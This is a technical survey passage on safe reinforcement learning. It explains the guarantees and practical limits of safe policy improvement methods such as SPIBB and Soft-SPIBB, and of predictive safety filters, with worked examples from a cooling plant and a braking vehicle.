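Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, prove a guarantee for a stricter version of this rule, which keeps every ratio in every state between 2 − C and C, for a constant C between 1 and 2. Their first theorem shows that, with finite sets of states and actions, performance never falls, and it converges to the best possible, if the initial policy gives every action a nonzero probability, the sampling covers every state, and each update uses exact advantages to find the exact optimum within the limits. PPO has the same convergence guarantee under these assumptions, but a neural network trained on samples doesn't meet them.

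### Online learning with a world model

*Deep SPI* mainly studies a system that learns a world model while it acts. The world model is a network that predicts future observations or their compressed (latent) representation. The model can be badly wrong about places the current policy rarely visits, because errors there hardly affect its average training loss. If it predicts a high reward in one of these places, a policy planned using the model will go there.

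The compression can also make an action look attractive when its average reward is negative. In a simplified version of an example from the paper, a system reaches state X with probability 0.9 and state Y with probability 0.1. The current policy almost always takes an action that is about equally good in both, so the network gives them the same representation. Another action gives a reward of 2 in X and −20 in Y. Occasional trials in X make it look attractive, but a policy that cannot distinguish the states and always takes this action gets an average reward of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2.

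Delgrange and colleagues show that small policy changes limit both problems. If the representation stays fixed during an update, the real gain is at least the gain predicted by the world model minus

ζ = T · ( L_R/γ + K·L_P ) · ( 1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ) )

T is the average episode length, L_R and L_P are the model's average errors in predicting rewards and next latent states, and K measures how sharply the model's predictions change between nearby latent states. D is now the largest ratio of new to old probability. Both error averages are over states that the current policy visits, so they can be measured, whereas earlier theorems require an error bound for every state and action.

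The theorem requires D < 1/γ. At γ = 0.95, no action's probability may grow by more than about 5% of its value, so a probability of 0.40 can rise to at most 0.42. PPO's range of 0.8 to 1.2 would meet the condition only for γ below 0.83. The margin ζ is also large. For example, it is about 5.6, more than five times the largest possible loss, when D = 1.02, episodes last 100 steps, rewards lie between 0 and 0.05 (so that returns lie between 0 and 1), transition predictions are perfect and the average reward error is 0.001.

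The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, subtracts the model's errors from the advantage and then applies PPO's clipping, so that changes to the representation are subject to the same limit as changes to the policy. On 57 Atari games, it scored at least as well as PPO overall. But clipping discourages large ratios without ruling them out, so these results show that a method inspired by the theorem works well but don't test the guarantee. A policy trained only on trajectories generated by the world model had a lower median score than PPO.

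Each guarantee in this family compares a policy with the one before it. If each update can lose up to ζ, the policy after 100 updates can perform up to 100ζ worse than the original baseline, unless someone measures performance along the way.

These methods also rely on fresh data after each update. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) explains why CPI, TRPO and PPO do not suit a fixed dataset. Requiring the new policy to stay near the original baseline everywhere makes the method too cautious where data are plentiful. If the policy only has to stay near its own previous version, repeated small steps lead to the policy that is optimal in the estimated model, which is the same result as having no limit.

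### Robust baseline regret

With a fixed dataset, the limit on change has to depend on what the data show. Petrik and colleagues start from an estimated model of the plant and an error function e(s, a). For each state and action, the true transition probabilities differ from the estimated ones by at most e(s, a) in total. The set Ξ contains every model that fits these limits, and the method looks for the policy with the largest guaranteed gain over the baseline π_b:

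maximise over π: min over M in Ξ of [ ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M) ]

The baseline scores 0, so the best score cannot be negative. If the true plant is in Ξ, the solution is at least as good as the baseline, with no margin.

Both policies face the same model M inside the minimum. A more common test compares the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case, although no single plant could produce both. Petrik's group gives an example with two plausible models, in which the policies have these returns:

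| Policy | Return in model 1 | Return in model 2 | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Policy A | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Policy B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The coin toss beats the baseline by 0.5 in either model. It fails the common test, because its worst return (1.5) is below the baseline's best (2). Even the baseline fails that test when compared with itself. The example also shows that the best policy may have to be random, since neither A nor B alone guarantees any gain.

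In the cooling plant, uncertainty about the weather makes each controller's return hard to predict, but it affects all controllers in much the same way, so it has little effect on the differences between their returns. Subtracting the baseline's return inside the minimum therefore removes most of this uncertainty.

Subtracting the baseline's return makes the problem harder to compute. In an ordinary robust MDP, which maximises the worst-case return of one policy, the worst model can be found state by state, because making one state worse never raises the return. With the baseline subtracted, making a state worse can lower both policies' returns. Whether the difference grows or shrinks depends on how often each policy reaches that state, which depends on the model at other states. Petrik and colleagues prove that maximising the guaranteed gain over the baseline is NP-hard, and so is computing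 that gain for a single given policy. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time polynomial in its size.

The problem is tractable in the special case where the effects of the baseline's actions are known exactly. The baseline's return is then the same in every plausible model, and the problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP. The group's practical algorithm assumes this case, on the grounds that the baseline produced the data and its actions are therefore the best documented. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* objects that if the baseline sometimes takes every action in every state, this assumption treats the whole model as exact, and the method ignores uncertainty altogether.

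### SPIBB

SPIBB makes the problem tractable by searching only among policies that differ from the baseline in ways the data can support. It first estimates an MDP by counting recorded transitions. If the records contain action a in state s 50 times, and 20 of those led to state s′, the estimated probability of that transition is 0.4. The estimated reward is the average recorded reward.

Next, the user chooses a count threshold N∧. SPIBB marks every state-action pair with fewer than N∧ observations as uncertain. The new policy must give each uncertain pair the same probability as the baseline does, and may redistribute only the remaining probability in each state.

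Within these limits, SPIBB uses policy iteration, a standard procedure that alternates two steps. It computes the value of every action in the estimated MDP under the current policy, and then, in each state, moves all the free probability to the best well-observed action. The paper illustrates this second step on one state with four actions:

| Action | Estimated value | Baseline probability | Enough data? | SPIBB | Relaxed variant |
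|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 0.1 | No | 0.1 | 0 |
| a₂ | 2 | 0.4 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| a₃ | 3 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| a₄ | 4 | 0.2 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action a₄ has the highest estimated value, but the estimate comes from few observations, so SPIBB keeps the action's probability at the baseline's 0.2. It also keeps a₁ at its baseline probability of 0.1, despite a low estimate, because a₁ has few observations too. SPIBB gives a₃ all of the 0.7 that the baseline splits between a₂ and a₃. This raises the average estimated value from 2.6 to 3.0, whereas an unrestricted method would always choose a₄, for an estimated value of 4. The relaxed variant of SPIBB can lower the probability of an uncertain action but not raise it, and it reaches 3.2. This variant has no proof of safety, although it often did better than SPIBB in the paper's simulations.

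The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's performance is no worse than the baseline's by more than

ζ = 4V_max/(1 − γ) · √( (2/N∧) · ln( 2|S||A|·2^|S| / δ ) ) − (estimated gain)

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and V_max is the largest absolute value a return can take. The estimated gain is the new policy's advantage over the baseline in the estimated MDP. The square root bounds the error in the estimated transition probabilities of any state-action pair observed at least N∧ times. The factor in front converts this into a bound on the combined error in the two policies' estimated performance.

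The estimated MDP may have completely wrong transitions for the uncertain pairs, but both policies take these actions with the same probabilities. The proof therefore merges each stretch of copied behaviour into one longer move, which begins with a well-observed action and ends at the next free choice. The data contain at least N∧ examples of each such move, so the proof does not need estimates of the individual steps. This works only if the baseline generated all the data, because stretches recorded under another controller would not show what happens under the copied behaviour.

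### What the bound requires

The standard test problem for SPIBB is a grid of 25 cells with four actions, and its returns lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, V_max = 1 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is

ln( 2 × 25 × 4 × 2²⁵ / 0.05 ) ≈ 25.6

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* first gives the number of observations that would make it safe to trust the estimated MDP everywhere, without copying anything:

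N∧ = 8V_max² / ( ζ²(1 − γ)² ) · 25.6

For a margin of ζ = 0.1, this is 320,000 × 25.6, or about 8.2 million observations of each state-action pair, and about 820 million for all 100 pairs. A plant that made one decision every five minutes would take about 7,800 years to record that many, even if it divided its time evenly among the pairs.

SPIBB drops the requirement that every pair reach the threshold, but its theorem has a larger constant. If we ignore the estimated gain, which nobody knows in advance, a margin of 0.1 requires N∧ ≈ 32.8 million. The SPIBB paper suggests that a factor of 2 in the error bound may be unnecessary, but nobody has proved this. Without that factor, the threshold would again be 8.2 million.

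Users choose much smaller thresholds in practice. With N∧ = 20, which the SPIBB paper uses in some of its experiments, the error term is

4/0.05 × √( 2/20 × 25.6 ) = 80 × 1.6 ≈ 128

No policy in this problem can lose more than 1, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at that threshold. The estimated gain is at most 1, which is too small to change this. The error term falls to 1 only at about 328,000 observations per pair. Scholl and colleagues tested the bounds of several provably safe algorithms and likewise found that they need huge amounts of data to be useful.

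The theorem justifies the general form of the rule, since more observations reduce the error and copying the baseline keeps poorly observed actions from adding to it. But the theorem gives no reason to think that 20 observations are enough. The evidence for thresholds of that size comes from simulations.

### Soft-SPIBB and the gap in its proof

SPIBB's threshold is abrupt. With N∧ = 20, the policy may not change an action seen 19 times at all, but it may change one seen 20 times completely. Soft-SPIBB, from Nadjahi and colleagues, replaces the threshold with an error budget ε in each state:

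Σₐ e(s, a) · | π(a|s) − π_b(a|s) | ≤ ε

The error e(s, a) is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations. Moving 0.1 of the probability between two actions seen 25 times each therefore uses as much of the budget as moving 0.4 between two actions seen 400 times each. SPIBB is the special case in which the error is infinite for actions seen fewer times than the threshold and ε/2 for the rest.

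Nadjahi's group proved two theorems. The first applies when the new policy has a nonnegative average advantage over the baseline in every state of the estimated MDP. The policy's loss relative to the baseline is then at most εV_max/(1 − γ). The group considered this condition too restrictive, and the Soft-SPIBB algorithms guarantee it only if they stop after one round of policy iteration. The second theorem replaces it with a limit on how quickly uncertainty grows along a trajectory. The expected error at the next state-action pair must be at most κ times the error at the current one, for some constant κ below 1/γ.

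Scholl and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail for any discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In their counterexample, a single action leads from the start to one of n final states with equal probability. Each final state gets about 1/n of the visits, so the average error there is at least √n times the error at the start. The assumption requires this factor to be less than 1/γ, which is about 1.05 at γ = 0.95. Two final states already give a factor of at least 1.41, so the assumption can fail even without an unusual plant or dataset.

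This shows only that Soft-SPIBB's proof does not cover the policies it produces, not that those policies are bad. Scholl's group proposes two kinds of repair. The Adv-Soft-SPIBB algorithms enforce the advantage condition and have a complete proof. Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB is a heuristic without such a proof, but it performed best of all the SPIBB algorithms in the group's experiments.

The advantage condition also reduces the data required for the bound. The bound's error terms involve only the values of the baseline's actions, so the factor 2^|S| disappears from the logarithm. In the 25-state example, Nadjahi's formulas limit the loss to at most 0.1 when ε = 0.005. With that ε and 1,000 observations of each action, the policy can move about 2% of the probability in a state. Switching completely from one action to another takes about 2.7 million observations of each, which is still far too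 many but about a twelfth of SPIBB's 32.8 million.

### Tighter bounds and shared structure

More than two thirds of the logarithm in the 25-state example comes from the factor 2^|S|, which appears because any state might follow any other, so the proof must bound the error for every possible set of next states. The number of observations needed per state-action pair therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of states.

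*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this factor by splitting each transition into a chain of yes-or-no questions. The first is whether the plant moved to state 1, the next is whether it moved to state 2 if not, and so on. Each question has only two outcomes, so 2^|S| becomes 2² = 4. The chain adds artificial states to the model, but their number appears only inside the logarithm. The construction is used only in the proof, so SPIBB itself is unchanged.

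A second version of the bound uses narrower intervals, which are possible because each answer is like the toss of a biased coin. The following table uses the formulas to calculate the number of observations per state-action pair for problems with four actions, with γ = 0.95, V_max = 1, δ = 0.05 and ζ = 0.1, again ignoring the estimated gain.

| States | SPIBB theorem | Yes-or-no chain | Chain with narrower intervals |
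|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33 million | 18 million | 13 million |
| 100 | 101 million | 22 million | 17 million |
| 1,000 | 903 million | 28 million | 22 million |

For about 100 states, *More for Less* reports a tenfold reduction from the chain alone, but its formulas give a factor of about 5. The chain makes the bound worse only in problems with very few states and many actions.

As Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge, these numbers are still infeasible. In their experiments, they therefore start from a conventional small threshold, compute the ζ that SPIBB's theorem assigns to it, and find the lower threshold that gives the same ζ under the new bounds. In the grid problem, the version with narrower intervals began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data as SPIBB. However, the guarantee is vacuous at both thresholds. With δ = 0.05, a threshold of 20 becomes about 11 under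 the yes-or-no chain, and either one limits the possible loss only to 128.

Knowledge of the plant can reduce the amount of data needed by far more. All the bounds so far treat each state-action pair as a separate unknown, but four identical chillers in a plant share the same dynamics. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) let the user declare which transitions depend on the same unknown parameters, then pool the data for those transitions. They also use the known structure to find and remove redundant actions. They report that these techniques together make SPI more data-efficient by several orders of magnitude.

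A rough calculation for the grid shows how this is possible. If the robot slips in the same way in every cell, and the user knows this, one unknown distribution with four outcomes replaces 100 distributions over 25 states. The formula that gave 8.2 million observations per pair, or 820 million in total, now gives a total of about 2.1 million. This reduction depends entirely on the declared structure. If one of the four chillers has a clogged filter, pooling their data will produce a high count but a wrong estimate for that chiller. Because the count is high, SPIBB will not fall back on the baseline.

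### When nobody wrote the baseline down

SPIBB copies action probabilities from the baseline policy, so it needs them as input. If human operators ran the plant, there is no record of these probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) replaces them with the action frequencies in the data and proves a guarantee relative to the true baseline, with an extra error term for the estimate. This makes SPIBB usable on more datasets but doesn't reduce the amount of data needed.

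The performance-difference identity shows how large the extra error could be. Suppose the estimated baseline misplaces 2.5% of the probability in every state and returns lie between 0 and 1. Each step can then lose up to 0.025 in value, and at γ = 0.95 these losses add up to as much as 0.5. A loss that large would occur only if the misplaced probability fell on bad actions in every state. Sampling errors don't systematically favor bad actions and will mostly cancel, but a worst-case theorem must also cover the case where they don't cancel.

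If the operators reacted to something the log didn't record, such as an arriving crowd, a policy that copies how often they took each action does not reproduce their behaviour. In the same recorded state, it will turn up the cooling as often as they did, but not on the same occasions.

### Finite and fully observed states

The theorems for fixed datasets rely on visit counts, so they require a finite number of states that recur in the data. A building with ten rooms, each in one of ten temperature bands, has ten billion states, even without including the weather. Almost all the counts would be zero, so SPIBB would return the baseline policy in nearly every state. Wider temperature bands reduce the number of states, but two situations grouped into the same state may develop differently, which violates the Markov assumption.

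For continuous problems, the SPIBB paper uses *pseudo-counts*, which give partial weight to observations of the same action in nearby states. It combines them with a neural network in an algorithm called SPIBB-DQN. The paper proves that the underlying update rule agrees with ordinary SPIBB in finite MDPs, but proves nothing comparable for the network. No theorem covers how to define "nearby", and if the definition is too broad, the algorithm will treat unfamiliar situations as well observed.

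The recorded state must also contain everything that affects what happens next. A cooling plant's sensors, for example, do not show how much heat the walls have stored, although past temperatures give some indication. In *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers*, Simão, Suilen and Jansen (2023) extend SPIBB to such problems, called partially observable MDPs. They assume that the baseline is a controller with finite memory, such as one that records whether the last hour was hot. An ordinary SPI algorithm can then use the observation and the memory's content together as the state.

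The proof holds if a finite memory is enough to act optimally. In the experiments, the approach also worked on some problems where finite memory is not enough. But the extension needs much more data. With 25 observations and four memory states, the enlarged problem has 100 states. According to the table, SPIBB's threshold rises from 33 million to 101 million samples per state-action pair, and there are four times as many pairs.

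### A baseline worth copying

SPIBB copies the baseline in the situations that the data cover least. For a cooling plant, these include heat waves and equipment faults, when mistakes do the most harm. Copying the baseline is a sensible default if engineers designed its rules for such events. If the baseline handles heat waves badly, SPIBB will keep that behaviour.

The baseline also has to be stochastic, as it did for HCPI. With a deterministic baseline such as the Sequence of Operations, alternative actions never appear in the data. SPIBB then keeps their probabilities at zero and returns the baseline unchanged, however much data there are. The ratio limits in *Deep SPI* have the same effect, because they do not allow the new policy to take any action that the old one never takes.

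Robust baseline regret can recommend a setpoint that the old controller never used, provided an engineer can defend a physical model of the chillers and a limit on the model's error. This is possible because Petrik's group allows the method's error function to come from knowledge of the system instead of counts. The guarantee then depends on that error limit, which can't be checked against the records because they contain no trials of the new setpoint.

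## What is proved for predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter puts no limit on the policy, unlike SPI methods, which limit how far a policy may depart from the baseline. The proofs therefore concern the filter's search for a safe plan and the model it uses. They hold for any policy, even one that always proposes the worst possible action.

### The search for a backup plan

Given the current state and a proposed action u_L, the filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger looks for N actions u₀, …, u_{N−1} that

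minimise ‖u₀ − u_L‖

subject to these conditions:

- The plan starts from the current state x₀, and every later state follows from the model: xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ).
- All states and actions in the plan satisfy the constraints.
- The plan stays in the region where the model is accurate.
- The last state, x_N, lies in the terminal safe set.

The objective depends only on u₀. The other actions in the plan show that u₀ is safe. If some allowed plan starts with u_L, the minimum is zero and the filter passes u_L unchanged.

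The machine rarely follows a plan to its end, because the filter makes a new one at the next step. The plan also doesn't have to accomplish the task. For a car on a race track, it could be to slow down and stop.

The terminal safe set contains states from which a known, simple controller can satisfy all constraints forever. The simplest such set is a single resting state. For the cooling plant, the terminal controller could be the Sequence of Operations, if engineers can identify states from which it reliably keeps every room below its limit.

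### When no new plan exists

The search can fail even if it succeeded one step earlier, so the algorithm has two fallbacks. At each time step it does the following:

1. Search for a plan with N steps. If there is one, apply its first action.
2. If there is none, and the last full-length plan dates from j steps ago with j < N, search for a plan with N − j steps and apply its first action.
3. If j has reached N, the machine is in the terminal safe set. Apply the terminal controller.

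In the second stage, the filter searches again with a shorter horizon, although it could replay the rest of the stored plan. The new search lets it still pick the safe action closest to the proposal. The filter returns to a full-length plan as soon as one exists.

### Proof for a perfect model

Suppose the filter found a plan u₀, …, u_{N−1} and applied u₀. If the model is exact, the machine is now in the predicted state x₁. The remaining actions u₁, …, u_{N−1} lead along the predicted path to the terminal set, so they form a valid plan with N − 1 steps. The shorter search in stage 2 therefore cannot fail. The same argument covers every later step until the machine reaches the terminal set, where the terminal controller takes over. Every state on the way satisfies the constraints. This guarantee requires only that the model is exact and that a plan existed at the start.

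This version allows the terminal controller to leave the terminal set, as long as it never violates a constraint. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues also assume that from every state in the terminal set, some action leads to another state in the set. The filter can then append this action to the old plan's remaining N − 1 actions to form a new N-step plan. So if an N-step plan exists now, one exists at the next step and, by induction, at every step after that. This property, called recursive feasibility, makes stages 2 and 3 unnecessary when the model is exact.

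The states from which a plan exists form a safe set that the filter can keep the machine in forever. The filter does not need this set to be computed in advance, which would be very hard for a machine with many state variables, but the only way to check whether a state belongs to the set is to solve the optimisation problem for that state.

### A vehicle in front of a wall

A vehicle moves along a line towards a wall at position 10. At each step its position changes by its velocity, and its velocity changes by the action u, which lies between −1 and 1. The vehicle starts at position 0 with velocity 3. The terminal set contains all states with zero velocity and a position of at most 10. The learned policy proposes full acceleration, u = +1.

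| Horizon N | Plan | Predicted positions | Filter returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1, −1, −1 | 3, 5, 6 | −1 |
| 4 | 0, −1, −1, −1 | 3, 6, 8, 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.25, −1, −1, −1, −0.25 | 3, 6.25, 8.5, 9.75, 10 | 0.25 |

With a horizon of three steps, the vehicle can reach standstill only by braking fully from the start, so the filter brakes hard even though the wall is still far away. A fourth step lets the vehicle coast before braking. With five steps, the wall, rather than the horizon, limits the first action. If the first action is u₀ ≥ 0 and the vehicle brakes fully afterwards, it stops at position 9 + 4u₀, which is at most 10 when u₀ ≤ 0.25.

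A longer horizon still gives 0.25, because no controller could stop in time after a larger first action. Five steps are therefore enough here for the filter to allow every safe action. After the filter applies 0.25, the vehicle must brake fully for the next three steps, whatever the policy proposes.

### Weak brakes

Now suppose the brakes have only 80% of their modelled strength, while acceleration works as modelled. The five-step filter still uses the original model, so it accepts 0.25 again. The table shows where the vehicle would go if the wall did not stop it.

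| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted position | 3 | 6.25 | 8.50 | 9.75 | 10.00 |
| Actual position | 3 | 6.25 | 8.70 | 10.35 | 11.20 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

The vehicle passes the wall at step 4, but the collision is already unavoidable at step 1, when the vehicle needs a distance of 8.25 to stop and has only 7. The filter cannot detect this yet, because the vehicle is exactly where the model predicted. At step 2 its velocity is 2.45 instead of the predicted 2.25. Even the modelled brakes could no longer stop it before the wall, so no plan of any length exists and both searches fail.

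A filter that plans with the weak brakes returns −0.0625 at the start, which is slight braking. The vehicle then reaches positions 3, 5.95, 8.10 and 9.45, and stops at 10. If the brakes are actually at full strength, the filter is only a little more cautious than necessary.

### Tubes and tightened constraints

Planning with the weakest plausible brakes works because it is obvious which error is dangerous. A cooling plant with several chillers and dozens of rooms may have no single model that is worst for every constraint. The usual solution is to plan with the best estimate and leave a margin. At each predicted step, the states the machine could actually be in form a region around the predicted state. Together these regions form a tube around the predicted path, and the whole tube has to satisfy the constraints. The filter achieves this by tightening the constraints on the predicted path,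 which keeps the path further from every limit.

In the braking example, the tube extends 0.2 beyond the prediction at step 3, 0.6 at step 4 and 1.2 at step 5. It grows quickly because nothing corrects the errors. In practice the filter measures the state and replans at every step, so it can respond to an error as soon as it appears. But a plan that already brakes at full strength cannot brake harder to correct an error, so the filter has to tighten the limits on actions as well as on states.

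Wabersich and Zeilinger let the margin grow along the plan. If we scale each limit to 1, the plan has to stay below 1 − εᵢ at step i, where

εᵢ = ε · (1 + r + r² + … + rⁱ⁻¹)

The designer chooses ε. The number r, which is less than 1, describes how well the machine can be steered back to a planned path. Some tracking controller must be able to shrink any small deviation by at least a factor of r per step, apart from a constant.

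The proof shows that one small model error cannot make the next search fail. If the machine ends up slightly away from its predicted state, the tracking controller can steer it back towards the rest of the old plan. If the model error is small enough, the deviation i steps later is at most rⁱε in the scaled units. This point was step i + 1 of the old plan, with margin εᵢ₊₁, and is now step i of the new plan, which requires only margin εᵢ. The difference between the two margins is exactly rⁱε, so the corrected path satisfies the new constraints. It is one step shorter than the old plan, as with a perfect model, and the rest of the argument is the same.

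The theorem states that for every ε > 0 there is an error limit ê > 0 such that the machine stays safe if a plan exists at the start and the model's errors never exceed ê. A larger margin allows larger errors but rules out more plans.

The remaining room depends heavily on r. With the values Wabersich and Zeilinger chose for a simulated pendulum (ε = 0.02 and r ≈ 0.995), the margin at the end of a 20-step plan is 38% of each limit. After 57 steps it would exceed 100%, so a plan longer than that could not satisfy the constraints. If the controller could halve deviations at every step, the margin would never exceed 4%. A longer horizon, which always helps when the model is perfect, therefore does not always help when the model is uncertain.

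Calculating ê also requires constants that are hard to obtain for a complicated machine. As a practical substitute, Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest that the designer sample starting states and plausible model parameters, simulate the filtered machine for each, and lower the permitted error until every simulation satisfies the constraints. If 300 independent simulations succeed, the failure rate under the sampled conditions is below 1% with 95% confidence. This is useful evidence but a weaker guarantee than the theorem's, and it depends on the sampled conditions being realistic.

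### Bounded errors and probabilities

A guarantee without probabilities, as in the worst-case paradigm, needs a hard bound on the model error, and engineers can seldom prove one for a model learned from data. They can, however, compute a region that contains the machine's true parameters with probability p, and derive from it a set of possible errors for each state and action. The proof then needs only one step of probability theory:

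Pr(always safe) ≥ Pr(errors always within their sets) × Pr(always safe, given such errors) ≥ p × 1

The only uncertainty is whether the errors stay within their sets. If they do, the machine is certain to stay safe, however long it runs.

The first factor does not shrink over time because the parameters are fixed. If there were instead a new gust of wind at each step, each with its own small chance of exceeding the bound, this factor would fall towards zero, like the chance of never overheating in the earlier example. A gust that exceeds the bound might not cause a violation, but the theorem no longer applies after it.

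The errors are usually larger where data are scarce, so Wabersich and Zeilinger require every step of the plan to stay where the estimated error is small enough. As the machine collects data and the estimates improve, the plan can enter regions it previously had to avoid, which lets the policy explore gradually.

Each update to the model produces a new region of plausible parameters, with its own chance of missing the true ones. If each of ten regions is right with probability 99%, Boole's inequality guarantees only a 90% chance that all ten are. A plan that was valid under the old model may also violate the tightened constraints under the new one. It is safer to update while the machine is at rest and to check that a plan exists before restarting.

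### Recovering when the filter has no answer

A strong gust, a worn brake or a bad starting state can leave the machine with no safe plan. The optimisation problem is then infeasible, and the filter has no action to return.

The standard remedy in predictive control is to soften the constraints. The filter's plan may exceed each state limit by an amount called a slack, and a penalty discourages large slacks. The limits on actions stay hard, since a motor cannot deliver more than its maximum torque. With the constraints softened, a plan always exists. If the penalty is large enough, the softened filter gives the same answer as the original whenever the original has one. But Wabersich and colleagues warn that the slacks may not shrink to zero over time, so the machine may never return to a state where the original filter works.

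*Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) explains why the usual proof technique, which shows that some quantity falls at every step, does not work for the total constraint violation, and offers a solution. Suppose the best plan violates a limit by 0.3 at its fourth step. One time step later, the rest of this plan has the same violation at its third step, so the total has not fallen.

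The solution is to tighten the soft constraints a little more at each step of the plan, so that the same violation counts for less as it comes closer. If the margin grows by 0.005 per step, a slack of 0.3 falls to 0.295 at the next time step, and the total has to fall. For plans that cannot reach the terminal set in N steps, the method uses a terminal control barrier function h_f. This function is at most zero on the terminal set, and some available action can reduce it everywhere else in a region around the set. Extending the plan by one step therefore brings its end closer to the terminal set.

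The smallest possible weighted total of violations is

h(x) = min [ α · (terminal slack) + sum of the other slacks ]

where α is a large weight. The weight has to be large because progress at the end of the plan must outweigh any constraint violations that the extra step adds. The theorem states that h is itself a control barrier function, so the small region around the terminal set in which h_f works grows into a much larger one. The algorithm first computes the smallest slacks for the current state, which it can do in parallel with the policy's own calculation. It then returns the action closest to the proposal that is compatible with those slacks. From any state in the larger region, the machine converges to the set where h = 0. There, a plan without violations exists again.

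The machine is guaranteed to converge to the target set if no further disturbances occur, but there is no guaranteed limit on how long this takes. The margins make the target set slightly smaller than the safe set of the original filter. In the 2021 paper's simulations, an unstable linear system and a car model returned to the target set from every starting point shown, all on the edge of the larger region.

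This counts as recovery only if the real system can return after violating the constraint. A room that reaches 27.5 °C can cool down again, and a car that drifts over a lane marking can steer back. In the braking example, the softened filter would brake as hard as possible when the search fails at step 2, which is the best action available. But in the theorem the vehicle can return from position 10.35, whereas the real vehicle has hit the wall.

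### A solver that is too slow

A predictive safety filter can use a valid plan only if the solver finds it before the action is due. Wabersich and colleagues say the central challenge for these filters is solving the optimization problem reliably in real time. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, a paper from 2026, still describes efficient prediction in safety filters as an open challenge.

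*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) reports computation times for a filter supervising a simulated car as it parks among obstacles, with a step of 100 ms and a horizon of 20 steps. On a fast desktop computer, the filter took about 80 ms per step on average when the policy proposed four manoeuvres at once. A comparison method that filtered each manoeuvre separately took 237 ms in one set of scenarios and 351 ms in the other. The simulation pauses while the solver runs, but a real car would keep moving, usually with its previous action still in force. Averages can also hide the slow steps that matter for safety. In one setting with a single manoeuvre, the average was 128 ms and the standard deviation was 51 ms.

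The safety proof requires only a valid plan, not the best one. If the solver stops early with a plan that satisfies all constraints, the action is still safe, though the filter may change the proposal more than necessary. The rest of the previous plan is also a good starting point for the next search.

If the solver finds no plan in time, the filter can apply the next action of the stored plan. This is as safe as a new plan if the model is perfect, but not if it is uncertain, because the proof then relies on a tracking controller that corrects the stored actions for errors. Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that the designer does not have to build this controller, because the proof only requires that one exists. But this holds only when the solver finishes, so the designer has to build the controller for the filter to stay safe when the solver misses its deadline.

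The solver may also fail to find a plan that exists. With a nonlinear model, the search can get stuck in a region that contains no valid plan. An operator who sees only the filter's output cannot tell whether this happened or whether no valid plan exists.

Doing most of the computation in advance can make the filter faster to run. The function h in the 2021 paper is continuous, so a neural network can approximate it, and the filter then only has to choose one action instead of a whole plan. But the theorem applies to the exact h, so any guarantee for the network also needs a bound on its approximation error.

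### A terminal set that is small or missing

A small terminal set makes the filter more cautious but does not make it unsafe. With a horizon of N = 3, the vehicle in the example had to brake fully, because only standstill counted as safe. A longer horizon compensates for this, as *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) also notes.

In Wabersich and Zeilinger's car model, planning ahead makes the safe set much larger than the terminal set. The lane extends 2 m to each side of the centre line. The published numbers imply that a car driving straight ahead at its target speed is in the terminal set only if it is within about 0.19 m of the centre. With a horizon of 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, the safe set reaches the edges of the lane for every heading that does not point away from the centre.

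Terminal sets for nonlinear machines can also introduce errors. The 2021 paper first designs a set for a linear approximation of the machine, then shrinks it until a numerical search finds no state in the set from which the nonlinear model would leave it. The search has to find the worst state in the whole set and may miss it on difficult problems. Repeating the search from random starting points, as the paper suggests, makes a mistake unlikely but does not rule it out.

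Leaving out the terminal set is more dangerous than making it small. Suppose the filter in the braking example only checks that the vehicle stays at or below position 10 for the next three steps. It accepts the proposed +1, because full braking afterwards gives positions 3, 7 and 10. One step later, the vehicle is at position 3 with velocity 4 and needs a distance of 10 to stop, so a collision is certain. A horizon of five steps would be enough here, but in general, proving that a horizon is long enough requires a terminal set or a similar argument.

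Jun and Joa's filter has no terminal set, and they state that it does not guarantee recursive feasibility. It still had no collisions in any of its parking runs, but those runs barely test whether the guarantee is needed. The modelled car reaches its commanded speed in one step, so it can stop from 3 m/s almost at once, and any collision-free plan leaves it the option of stopping at the next position. A real car needs time to brake, so the missing terminal set could matter for it.

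### Safe but stuck

None of these theorems guarantees that the machine will complete its task. In 50 of Jun and Joa's scenarios, a wall blocked the parking manoeuvre that the policy rated most likely. An ordinary predictive filter, which stayed as close as possible to that manoeuvre, avoided every collision but never parked, typically stopping near the wall. Jun and Joa's filter accounts for all four manoeuvres together, so it can switch to another when the most likely one is blocked. With a 20-step horizon, it parked in all 50 scenarios.

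The objective is also short-sighted because it minimises only the change to the current action. Wabersich and colleagues compared a filter using this objective with an ideal filter that knew all future proposals. They tested both on a simulated pendulum, with proposed actions that were deliberately unsafe for the first six seconds. The ideal filter intervened during the first two seconds and could then let every proposal through. No real filter can do this, because the policy has not yet made its later proposals.

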